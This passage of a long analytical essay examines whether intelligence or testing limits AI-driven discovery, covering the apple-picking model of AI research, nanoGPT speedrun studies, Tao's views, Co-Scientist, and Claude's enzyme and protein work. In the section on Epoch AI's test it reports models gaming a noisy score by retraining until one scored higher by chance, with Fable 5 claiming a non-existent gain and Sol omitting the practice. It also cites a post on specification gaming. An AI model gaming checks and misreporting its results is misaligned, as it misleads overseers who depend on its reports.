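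All-or-nothing scoring is usually correct for discoveries, because a proof with one false step is not a proof. The jump in results is then real even if the underlying improvement was gradual. But if models are improving gradually rather than lacking a faculty, there should be warning before the jump, because weaker models should already succeed occasionally or with help. This happened with several problems in 2026. GPT-5.5 could disprove the unit distance conjecture when given a small hint, and Sol and Fable could match one of Astra's results. However, these are all problems that some model has solved, so they can't show whether progress on the unsolved ones is also gradual.

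The argument about concepts also fits this formula. If steps differ in difficulty, the chance of success is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, which is zero if any factor is zero. Someone who thinks that a theorem needs a new concept, and that models can't invent one, is claiming that one of the steps has a probability of zero. Better reliability on the other steps would not help. Such a threshold would apply only to some problems.

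### Does more ability keep helping people?

Multiplication may also explain why scientists differ so much in output. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested that publishing a paper depends on about eight abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write. If output is the product of all eight, a scientist who is 50% better at each will produce about 25 times as much (1.5^8).

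Many psychologists have believed in a different kind of threshold, a level of intelligence above which more makes no difference to creative work. They often put it at an IQ of about 120. In 1921 Lewis Terman of Stanford University began to follow more than 1,500 Californian children with very high test scores. None of them won a Nobel Prize in science, but two children his testers had turned away did, including Shockley. This well-known story seems to support the threshold, but with so few prizes to count, it mainly shows that a single childhood test misses some people.

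The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, is much better evidence. Its researchers gave able children of about 12 the SAT, a university entrance test hard enough to separate the very able from the exceptional. In 2007, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 participants from the top 1% of ability, whom researchers had followed for more than 25 years. Even within this group, those with higher scores at 12 or 13 later achieved more, including more patents and scientific publications. In 2008, they compared people with the same level of degree and again found that those with higher mathematics scores had produced more, so access to better qualifications does not fully explain the extra output.

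In the 2007 study, the balance between children's mathematical and verbal scores also predicted the field of their later achievements. Those relatively stronger in mathematics tended towards patents and scientific posts, and those relatively stronger verbally tended towards literature and the humanities. In people too, an uneven profile affects the kind of contribution someone makes.

These studies count patents and papers, most of which are not major discoveries, and ability at 13 is correlated with interest and opportunity. Still, the studies found no sign that output levels off as ability rises, so there is little reason to expect the benefits of greater ability to stop at the human level. They can't show the minimum ability needed for discovery, because every child in them started in the top 1%.

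## Are some problems out of reach of a weaker system however often it tries?

The formula for many attempts applies to a single problem that the system has some chance of solving. On a long list, that chance may be good for some problems and practically zero for others. Suppose a system tries 1,000 open problems once each and solves 20. If it had a 2% chance on every problem, trying each one 50 times would solve about 640. If it could solve those 20 easily and had no chance with the other 980, trying each one 50 times would still solve only 20.

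A system's reach is the share of problems in a field that it has some chance of solving. Reach is 100% in the first case and 2% in the second, but the first pass produces 20 successes in both, so someone who sees only that result can't tell whether more computing would solve more problems.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, picture the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. Manish Shetty is a colleague of Cunningham's at METR, and R&D stands for research and development. People can reach every apple, though they pick slowly. An AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but only up to a certain height. After some amount of picking by both, the share of apples left on the tree is

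share remaining = λ·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·exp(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, 1 − λ is the share that only people can reach, and x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and agent effort. The rates r_H and r_A measure how fast one unit of each kind of effort finds apples that are still on the tree. The function exp(−y) equals 1 when y is 0 and falls towards zero as y grows. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people pick.

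Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples and, for the same money, finds them ten times as fast as people do (r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1).

| Share within the agent's reach (λ) | Agent effort | Human effort | Share of apples remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 40.4% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 40.0% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 36.8% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14.9% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 20.5% |

An agent picks nearly all the low apples with five units of effort. Another five units make almost no difference, because few apples remain within its reach. People are slower at first and overtake the agent only once each has spent about 9.2 units. If both then double their effort, people leave 16% of the apples and the agent leaves 40%. Cunningham and Shetty therefore write that one agent can be as good as one person even though two agents are not as good as two people.

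The combined result shows how a system weaker than people can still extend their work. After 10 units of human effort, 36.8% of the apples remain, and five units of agent effort then bring this down to 14.9%, far better than the best human result. But the same agent working alone would have stopped at 40%, which is worse than the human result it started from. A system that beats a human record therefore may not have been able to reach that record by itself.

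Someone with a fixed budget should spend on the agent first, then switch to people when an extra unit spent on either would pick the same number of apples. In this example, the switch comes after about 2.6 units. Dividing a budget of 15 units this way leaves 12.9% of the apples unpicked, compared with 14.9% for the division in the table and 22.3% if people do all the work.

Raising λ from 0.6 to 0.8 achieves what the old agent could not achieve with any amount of extra effort. Cunningham and Shetty infer that each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump in progress, after which the returns to agent effort fall and people again make most of the progress, at their earlier rate. This contradicts the standard economic models of AI research, in which better AI permanently raises the rate of progress.

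### Machines that jump but do not climb

Terence Tao had a similar picture of mathematics. In *Terence Tao*, an early 2026 podcast interview, he described it to Patel as a mountain range in the dark, with walls from three feet to a mile high. Mathematicians light candles, draw maps and look for a partial way up. He compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. They sometimes jump in the wrong direction but can get over the lowest walls.

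Tao thought that AI tools could not work through a problem in steps. Two mathematicians working together try an idea, see where it fails, adjust it and gradually learn which approaches don't work. An AI tool could imitate a little of this, but mostly it failed and tried again without building on partial progress, and it lost whatever it had learned when a new session began.

Tao's evidence came from the Erdős problems. AI had helped to solve about 50 of some 1,100, and about 600 were still open. Nearly all of the 50 were problems that almost nobody had written about, and their solutions combined an obscure technique with a known result. Tao knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on every problem at once, but none had yet produced another solution by AI alone.

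If each of the 600 problems had even a 1% chance of being solved in one sweep, a single sweep should have solved about six, and three sweeps would almost certainly have solved several. The models of that time therefore did not have an equal chance of solving every problem. But three sweeps are too few to rule out chances of one in 10,000, so those models might still have solved the remaining problems with many more attempts.

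Patel drew an optimistic conclusion from the same facts. Once AI systems reach a certain level of difficulty, he said, they can solve every problem at that level, and nobody can make a million copies of Tao to do the same. Tao agreed that AI tools excel at breadth and human experts at depth. He proposed that mathematicians set much broader classes of problems, let moderately competent AI systems make all the easy observations, and have people work on the hard parts that remain.

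An experiment in AI research gives some support to Tao's point about climbing. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its staff had to remind the agents to keep improving on each new record, not just beat the starting figure of 3,500 steps, although the instructions already said so. The agents then built on their own records, so with a little supervision they could climb on a problem with a score for partial progress.

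### Deep and shallow improvements to nanoGPT

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. Contributors cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 1.4 minutes in early 2026. The contest documents every record time and the change that produced it, so it is a rare history of people and AI improving the same training process. According to METR (2026), the contest had credited AI agents with four recent records by April 2026.

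Cunningham and Shetty contrast those records with the deepest human ones. In October 2024, Muon, a new method for adjusting the model's numbers during training, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, or 21%. Developers have since used Muon to train far larger models, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Two of the AI contributions used tricks that any experienced programmer would recognise. One, from the company Hiverge, replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%. The other joined two operations so that the chip did not have to write out an intermediate result, for a gain of about 0.9%.

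The percentages make the contrast look larger than it is. Muon arrived when the record was still over half an hour and there was plenty to gain, whereas METR found that no contribution since the 19th record has gained more than 8%. A large gain also doesn't require a deep idea. Human contributors got 32% by combining techniques that others had already published, and 8% by installing a newer version of a software library. Muon's novelty and its success elsewhere are better evidence of its depth.

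Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran a similar test in March 2026 with a project called autoresearch. An agent repeatedly changed the training program of a small language model, trained it for about five minutes on one chip and kept the change if the result improved. It tried around 700 changes in about two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match an older model, GPT-2, by about 11%. Karpathy had tuned the program by hand and missed all of these improvements.

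About 3% of the agent's attempts succeeded, so it relied on many tries and a good way to check them. Most of the successful ones adjusted existing settings, and even a change of random seed counted as a success. Karpathy wrote that the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)" and that the agents seemed "cagey" about open-ended ideas. The run could not show whether another 700 attempts would have found another 20 improvements, but Cunningham and Shetty expect far fewer.

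A July study by METR (2026) tested that expectation by measuring how progress on nanoGPT depends on spending. Each 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, based on how long two leading contributors said their records had taken. This cost stayed about the same while the record time fell from three minutes to one and a half. That fits the equation, in which a unit of human effort always removes the same proportion of what remains.

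METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and started them from the record of March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived repeated testing. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while people would have gained about 4% for the same money at the estimated rate. The agents achieved more than people would have on the same budget only below about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. These thresholds are uncertain, because if people needed $10,000 for each 1%, the one for Opus 4.8 would rise to $14,400.

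The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings. It also found a faster way to load the training data by studying where each step lost time, and the maintainer called that idea the "coolest one".

In METR's data, the older models stopped improving as spending rose, but the newer ones kept gaining by roughly the same amount each time spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. METR describes the agents' progress as L-shaped, meaning a fast start and then a flat line, as the apple-picking model predicts. That description fits the older models better than the newer ones.

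Such a curve can arise even when the system could eventually solve every problem. Suppose there are six equal groups of problems, where the chance of success per attempt is 1 in 10 for the first group, 1 in 100 for the second, and so on down to 1 in a million. A system that makes 100 attempts at each problem solves about 29% of them. With 1,000 attempts it solves 46%, and with 10,000 it solves 62%. Each further sixth takes ten times as many attempts as the one before, so with an ordinary number of attempts, the hardest problems look much like ones the system could never solve.

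In both pictures, it makes sense to stop spending on the agent when people become cheaper. But if computing becomes much cheaper, the old agent will start solving harder problems if its chances are spread out, and won't if it has a true ceiling. METR's runs were too short to show which picture is right for nanoGPT, and λ is best understood as the share of problems that a system can solve at a price someone would pay.

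### When the agent has to find the idea

Tuning a training program is a narrow part of research, because someone else has chosen the goal and the score. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested AI models on something closer to a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Each had to invent a way of further training a language model that would beat a strong existing method. Their results were compared with those of a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

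Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers allowed for the extra time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up. Both models had trained near-identical versions repeatedly until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out.

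Repeated attempts were counterproductive here because the verifier was weak. Its score was noisy, so extra attempts made a useless method look useful, and people had to check all the results by hand.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read the paper in training. They did better but still fell short of the paper's performance. Fable 5.1 tried to build the paper's method and gave up after several bad results, so the shortfall was partly a failure to carry out an idea it already had.

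The standard was severe, though. Researchers published that paper because their method worked, and most teams trying to invent a training method on a fixed budget would not match it either. At 15%, the models were far below a successful human project, but nobody ran the test on people, so how the models compare with a typical project is unknown.

Such tests also can't measure progress unless a score already exists. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) addressed this weakness by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. According to MIT Technology Review,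 the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, which Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, one of the study's leaders, called "nowhere close to the mark" for a top conference.

How the agents failed matters more to this question than the verdict does. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post from the same team, reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to it. An agent that behaves like this spends its last five days on variations of one attempt, so giving it sixty days might not help much. The study has only two cases, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. A check with a second leading model reproduced the failures.

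Agents sometimes change more than the settings. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can improve training algorithms, 122 of 263 submissions changed how the model learns, not just how the run was configured. Those submissions scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol spent $434 on a typical task, much more than Claude Opus 5, but scored lower. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that all five models it tested fell below its target on 25 research tasks in which the agents had to design their own experiments and measures.

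### Did reach rise, or did "easy" change its meaning?

By late 2026, within months of Tao's interview, AI systems had settled the unit distance conjecture, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which are hard to describe as low-hanging fruit. One response is that these problems must have been easier than they looked, since an AI solved them.

Cunningham and Shetty define a low-hanging apple as whatever is easy for the agent. Under this definition, the response that "agents pick only low-hanging fruit" is true of any agent, even one that solved every open problem in mathematics. The claim is informative only if someone judges how hard a problem is before the agent tries it.

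Such judgements exist for mathematics. Erdős prized the unit distance problem, and the Clay Institute put the other two on its prize list in 2000. Some experts were wrong about what the proofs would require, but a problem that strong mathematicians failed to solve for decades was not easy for people, though it may have been easy for the model.

The better explanation is that more problems came within reach. The sweeps that Tao described went through the whole Erdős list and found nothing more. By May a newer model had solved one of the most prized problems on it. Since the problem was the same, the model or the way people used it must have changed. Tao had allowed for this, saying that the next big advance might breach "a few more" walls and that some famous problem might be solved by a route everyone else had missed. The unit distance proof fits that description well. But he underestimated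 how many problems would be solved and how hard some of them were.

Part of the increase came from people putting the problems to AI systems at all, since publicly available models could solve a few of the same problems when given a hint or just the question. Researchers could test whether a new system also solves problems that an older one can't by giving the older one thousands of attempts at each problem the new one solved. If the older system eventually solved many of them, the new system had mainly raised the success rate per attempt. If it solved almost none, the range of problems that AI could solve had grown.

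Newer AI systems can also do more in AI research, though they started from a lower level. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes a test of how well agents train other models, on which scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 in about six months. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Fable 5 beat the record for quickly training an image-recognition network when Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not, although it was also the best at exploiting loopholes in the task. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, published by the company Recursive in June 2026, reports that its automated system set the best results on three benchmarks, one of them for the speed of training small models. Recursive chose which results to publish, but others can easily check whether a program is faster.

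Cunningham and Shetty would expect these gains when new agents appear, so the gains do not count against a limit for each system. They do make the limit less useful for prediction, because progress looks steady from outside if each new model raises the limit after a few months. Cotra and Denain, writing with Cunningham in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), report that the errors OpenAI's base models make when predicting unseen text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A rapid series of one-time jumps could produce such a curve, but so could a lasting acceleration or a cause unrelated to agents. Telling the first two apart would require a pause between models.

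### What the equation leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that each apple has a single height, the same for people and agents. If people and agents found the same things hard, an agent able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have no trouble with a conference paper or a question about a picture. Agents in 2026 are far above people on some branches and well below them on others, so λ describes how well a system suits one kind of problem, not its general intelligence. Cunningham and Shetty partly allow for this by drawing a separate tree for each area of AI development. They expect agents to do well at improving prompts, where tests are cheap, and badly at pretraining, where full-scale tests are expensive.

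The basic equation assumes that people can also reach every apple, given enough time. That was a natural assumption in April 2026, but it now needs an argument, because nobody can say whether people would ever have found the proofs that AI systems produced that autumn. Cunningham and Shetty built a second version of the model to study AI that improves itself. In that version, an agent's height grows with the apples already picked, and agents can reach higher than people.

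The apple tree model also has a fixed set of apples, and picking one has no effect on the others. Real discoveries make further ones possible. Sawin could give the unit distance proof a definite exponent only because there was a proof to improve, and Cunningham and Shetty accept that each human discovery creates room for agents to find more. The model also leaves out partial progress, since each apple is either picked or not, yet partial progress is much of what Tao means by climbing. Claude's August result on the Riemann hypothesis, which fell short of a proof, was progress of this kind.

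The equation also treats agents and people as working separately, so it leaves out people who use agents as assistants. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster with the help of either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. An agent that could not finish a project alone may still help a person reach the high apples sooner, which changes r_H but not λ.

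Cunningham and Shetty's estimate of the value of agents is also imprecise. They put it at about a week of professional work on a heavily optimised algorithm in one place and at around a month in another.

Finally, the equation includes only thinking effort as an input to progress. But in most runs, METR's nanoGPT agents spent between 70% and 90% of their budgets on experiments, even though a single experiment in that task takes less than two minutes.

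## Is intelligence what limits discovery in the experimental sciences?

An experiment on nanoGPT takes less than two minutes, but a biologist may wait weeks for one result, and a drug company waits years to learn whether a treatment helps patients. When testing is that slow, it may limit discovery more than the quality of ideas does.

### Can thinking replace measurement?

Whether a drug cures a disease depends on what the molecule does inside a living body, and nobody has measured most of that. In mathematics, by contrast, a conjecture follows, or fails to follow, from definitions and assumptions that mathematicians have already written down. A system that reasons well enough needs no further information to find a proof, and a proof checker can often confirm it in minutes.

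More thinking probably cannot replace measurement. Suppose two explanations of a disease predict the same result for every experiment anyone has done. Even a system far more intelligent than any doctor could not tell from that evidence which is right. It could design an experiment to distinguish them, but someone would still have to run it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* that systems that draw only on published papers are "largely limited to recombination" and that systems able to gather new evidence are better placed to go further.

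The opposing view is that thinking can replace a great deal of measurement in a field with a simple hidden structure. For example, finding out how strongly each of 1,000 drugs affects each of 1,000 types of cancer cell takes a million experiments if the effects follow no pattern. But if every drug works through some mix of the same five mechanisms, and each cell type has its own sensitivity to each mechanism, then five numbers describe each drug and five describe each cell type. A drug's effect on a cell type is its strength on each mechanism multiplied by the cell's sensitivity to that mechanism, added up over all five. A scientist who realises this can test five of the drugs on every cell type and every drug on five of the cell types, which takes 9,975 experiments, and calculate the other 990,025 results.

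Real measurements contain errors, so a laboratory would need more experiments than that, but still a small fraction of a million. Insight removes about 99% of the work in this example, but some experiments are still necessary because the five numbers that describe a new drug have to be measured for that drug.

Protein folding turned out to be a field of this kind. The sequence of a protein's building blocks largely determines its shape, and comparing related proteins across species helps show which parts touch, because touching parts tend to change together. AlphaFold could therefore predict most shapes without new measurements, although it first needed the shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Cunningham suggests that many problems are versions of a few dozen standard ones. If that holds outside computing, more fields may have a structure that a clever enough system could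 find. Nobody knows in advance which fields those are, so the recent laboratory results are the best evidence available.

### Drugs that killed leukaemia cells

Google built Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents that proposes hypotheses, because it believed ideas were scarce. When it published the system, Google DeepMind (2026) called the search for "needle-in-a-haystack ideas" a significant bottleneck for progress.

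*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents, all based on Google's Gemini model. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any preferences and limits on the experiments available. Some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticise them. The hypotheses then compete in a tournament, where an agent stages a debate between two of them and picks a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do, which rises when it wins, especially against a highly rated opponent. Other agents rewrite and combine the best hypotheses and enter the results in the tournament.

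Over 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's output rose the longer it worked, with no sign of levelling off. But AI judges produced those ratings, so the system may only have become better at producing output that its own judges rated highly. Gottweis and colleagues therefore asked biomedical experts to rank the output of four AI systems, with 1 as the best, on 11 goals that the experts had written. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 that four equally good systems would each average. Gottweis and colleagues say that such small comparisons can't support firm conclusions.

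The laboratory tests are better evidence. In the first, the system looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026), experts selected the most promising proposals, and three of the five drugs tested were active against the cancer in the laboratory. Gottweis and colleagues report that some of the proposed drugs killed leukaemia cells selectively, at concentrations doctors could use.

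Three successes in five tests are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The result is also hard to judge without knowing how often drugs chosen by specialists alone would pass the same test. Scientists played a large part, guiding the system and deciding which drugs to test. The tests used cells in a dish, whereas halicin worked in mice. It is not known whether any of the three drugs helps patients.

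The second test concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist proposed targets among the chemical switches that control which genes are active. Experts picked three of its 15 top-ranked proposals, and targeting two of them reduced scarring in organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells.

In the third test, the researchers asked Co-Scientist to explain how some pieces of DNA that spread with the help of viruses reach many species of bacteria, although such viruses usually infect only a few. They had already worked out the answer but had not published it. A virus's tail determines which bacteria it can enter, and Co-Scientist proposed that the pieces of DNA combine with tails from different viruses. This matched the unpublished finding.

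This test shows the system's reasoning most clearly, since the experiments were already done and only the idea was missing. But the researchers had supplied a question they knew was worth asking and had a definite answer. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes most of the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and a rival, Robin, as straightforward proposals that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also interprets the results of some types of experiment and suggests follow-up studies. According to Nature Asia, the treatments Robin proposes still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

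### Finding something in data that already exist

Anthropic's search with about 950 Claude agents tested whether more thinking can produce discoveries from existing laboratory measurements. Public databases of genetic sequences now hold billions of proteins and double in size every four years, according to *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. Ordinary search programs sort the sequences by features chosen beforehand, so they miss anything unexpected. A biologist might notice it but can't read billions of sequences.

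The agents looked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that bacteria often use to fight viruses. They had one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks along the way. In 21.5 hours they collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

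The main finding came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting the pattern. The pattern, found in viruses that infect bacteria, consists of 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long. It resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

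Recognising a repeated sequence doesn't take exceptional intelligence. Yoon and colleagues trace the model's ability to do it to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. The agents had an advantage over people because they could read far more of the database that closely.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". They also chose the family of enzymes and did the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He says such systems are very good at grunt work when experts direct them. The researchers knew which enzymes were likely to be worth searching, and instructions from someone without that knowledge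 might not have led to a discovery.

Human scientists then showed that the virus copies the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that in existing data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The virus probably uses them for something, but nobody knows what. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nothing yet suggests that the system can edit genes.

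Working out what a pattern in DNA does can take decades, as it did with CRISPR. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987. In 2005 several groups found that the stretches of DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and suggested that bacteria use them for defence. That discovery came from existing data, but it became possible only once biologists had sequenced enough viruses. An experiment confirmed the idea in 2007, and gene editing followed in 2012. A system like Claude might have found the matches soon after the sequences appeared, but it could not have found them in 1987, however intelligent it was.

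### Designing proteins where the structure is known

The best support for the hidden-structure view comes from a case that relies on what biologists already know about protein shapes. A protein binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, for example to block it. In August 2026 Anthropic had two Claude models design binders for 15 targets. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that they succeeded on 14 of the targets and that 22% to 35% of individual designs bound. A specialist would typically have needed weeks or months per target.

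Even at the lower rate, a team that tests a dozen designs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds, if the designs succeed independently. But success rates varied widely around the average, and every design for one of the 15 targets failed.

Claude ran open-source programs that predict and design protein shapes, rather than working out how proteins fold itself. It chose which programs to use and which results to keep. This shortcut was possible because the programs had learned from protein shapes that laboratories measured over decades. The work also took a lot of computing. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) gives a computing limit of $10,000 per target, or about 2,500 hours on a powerful chip.

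According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside laboratories tested the binders, and Anthropic promised further measurements to confirm the figures. Binding is only an early step towards a drug, which must also reach the right part of the body, have the intended effect and do no serious harm. Nobody has a database of those outcomes as large or as well organised as the record of protein shapes.

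### When agents can't reach the data

Sometimes the measurements exist but an AI agent can't retrieve them reliably. In 2026, Laura Luebbert, who develops software for biologists, and colleagues tested AI agents on retrieving virus sequences from a public database. Many of the database's search filters are available only on a web page made for people. The agents received 120 requests, such as one for all Ebola sequences from human patients in Africa between two dates, above a certain length and quality.

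The systems' average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. One request should have returned 266 sequences, but an older Claude model found 106, 15 and 5 in three successive tries. When the researchers used these three sets of results to estimate when the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa began, one set led to an estimate of 1922.

They then gave the agents a program that carries out the retrieval the same way every time. Every system's accuracy rose above 90%, with the best at 99.7%, and the gap between strong and weak models almost closed. Luebbert concludes that the choice of model became much less important. Without the program, the newer models had done much better than the older ones, and she expects that future models may not need it. Greater ability can therefore overcome poor access to data, but a well-made tool can do so more cheaply.

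### What scientists thought of the ideas

Laboratory tests cover only the few ideas that somebody chose to test. Bao and colleagues, led by the sociologist James Evans of the University of Chicago, collected opinions on many more. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to judge ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers.

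For each paper, a model extracted the research question, the background and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers removed passages that revealed the hypotheses, and 26 models then proposed their own. Each author rated five of the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, yielding 25,139 sets of ratings.

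The models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, the hypothesis that an expected effect will be absent. Researchers propose one in only about 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where researchers had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. These proposals are valuable because they can stop a field from pursuing an effect that doesn't exist.

Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from what scientists publish. Researchers tend not to publish failed experiments, so the papers used to train a model mostly describe effects that exist. If they are right, much of the problem is missing data, and a more intelligent model trained on the same papers would have to work out for itself which approaches had already failed.

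Models that answer without first reasoning in writing also tended to propose similar ideas, but the ideas from models that reason first were as varied as the authors' own. This weakens the common complaint that AI will make everyone study the same things. Scientists may themselves narrow what gets studied, because they preferred ideas that were probably true and close to their own work over novel ones. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's ideas even when they rated them as highly as others did.

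An AI that could tell which ideas deserve a test would save laboratories a lot of work, so the researchers asked three leading models of 2025 to rate the same hypotheses. The correlation with the scientists' ratings did not exceed 0.35 on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The AI judges gave nearly everything a fairly good score. They also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, in one case by 6.67 to 4.36 on a nine-point scale. This casts doubt on any system that relies on AI judges to choose its best ideas, including Co-Scientist's tournament. However, Gottweis and colleagues found that the tournament's ratings roughly agreed with those of their small group of experts.

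Training on the scientists' ratings worked much better than using a stronger model, because the stronger models had no record of what experts think. Bao and colleagues further trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. It then correctly predicted, 69% of the time, which of two biology hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. For comparison, two reviewers of the same two conference papers agreed on which was better 61% of the time.

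The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true. Experts can be wrong, as the mathematicians who believed the unit distance conjecture were. A proof corrected them within days, but in biology a correct idea that experts reject may never be tested.

### More ideas or more tests?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl modelled a researcher who works down a list of candidates, such as molecules, and pays to test each one. An AI predicts which are most likely to work and puts them at the top. Better predictions make success more likely and shorten the search. But the economists found that the gains may not appear without a large investment in testing capacity.

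Suppose one of 1,000 molecules works. A weaker AI can narrow the list to 100 molecules that include the one that works, and a stronger AI can narrow it to 10.

| Tests the laboratory can afford | Chance of success without AI | With the weaker AI | With the stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With one test, the weaker AI raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point. With 10 tests it adds 9 points, and with 100 it adds 90. The stronger AI's advantage is greatest in a laboratory that can run about 10 tests, where it is certain to succeed and the weaker AI would probably fail. With 100 tests, the two AIs do equally well. Anthropic seems to recognize the importance of testing, since the protein design competition it announced in September offers laboratory tests for more than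 5,000 designs.

It also matters whether the AI produces ideas faster or produces better ones. If it takes one year to find a drug candidate and ten to test it, an AI that finds candidates instantly shortens the process by only about 9%. But an AI that raises the share of candidates that pass from one in ten to one in five halves the number of trials needed for each successful drug. So the claim that better hypotheses yield little is too strong when most candidates fail, as they do in medicine, though it is true that more hypotheses of the same quality yield little.

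The stronger AI can shorten the list to 10 only if existing data contain some sign of which molecules are better. Suppose the right molecule differs from the other 99 on the weaker AI's list only in how the human liver breaks it down, and nobody has measured that for any of them. Then no system, even one far more intelligent than a person, can shorten the list by reasoning alone.

A more intelligent system could still plan the measurements better. If one of 100 molecules works and a laboratory can mix them without their interfering with each other, it can test 50 at once and keep halving the group that contains the right one. This takes at most seven tests, while testing one molecule at a time could take 99. No plan can guarantee success in six tests, because six yes-or-no answers have only 64 possible combinations, too few to tell 100 molecules apart. In clinical trials, doctors can't give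 patients 50 experimental drugs at once, and even with the best plan, researchers may have to wait years for the results of each trial.

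## How does the answer change forecasts of AI progress?

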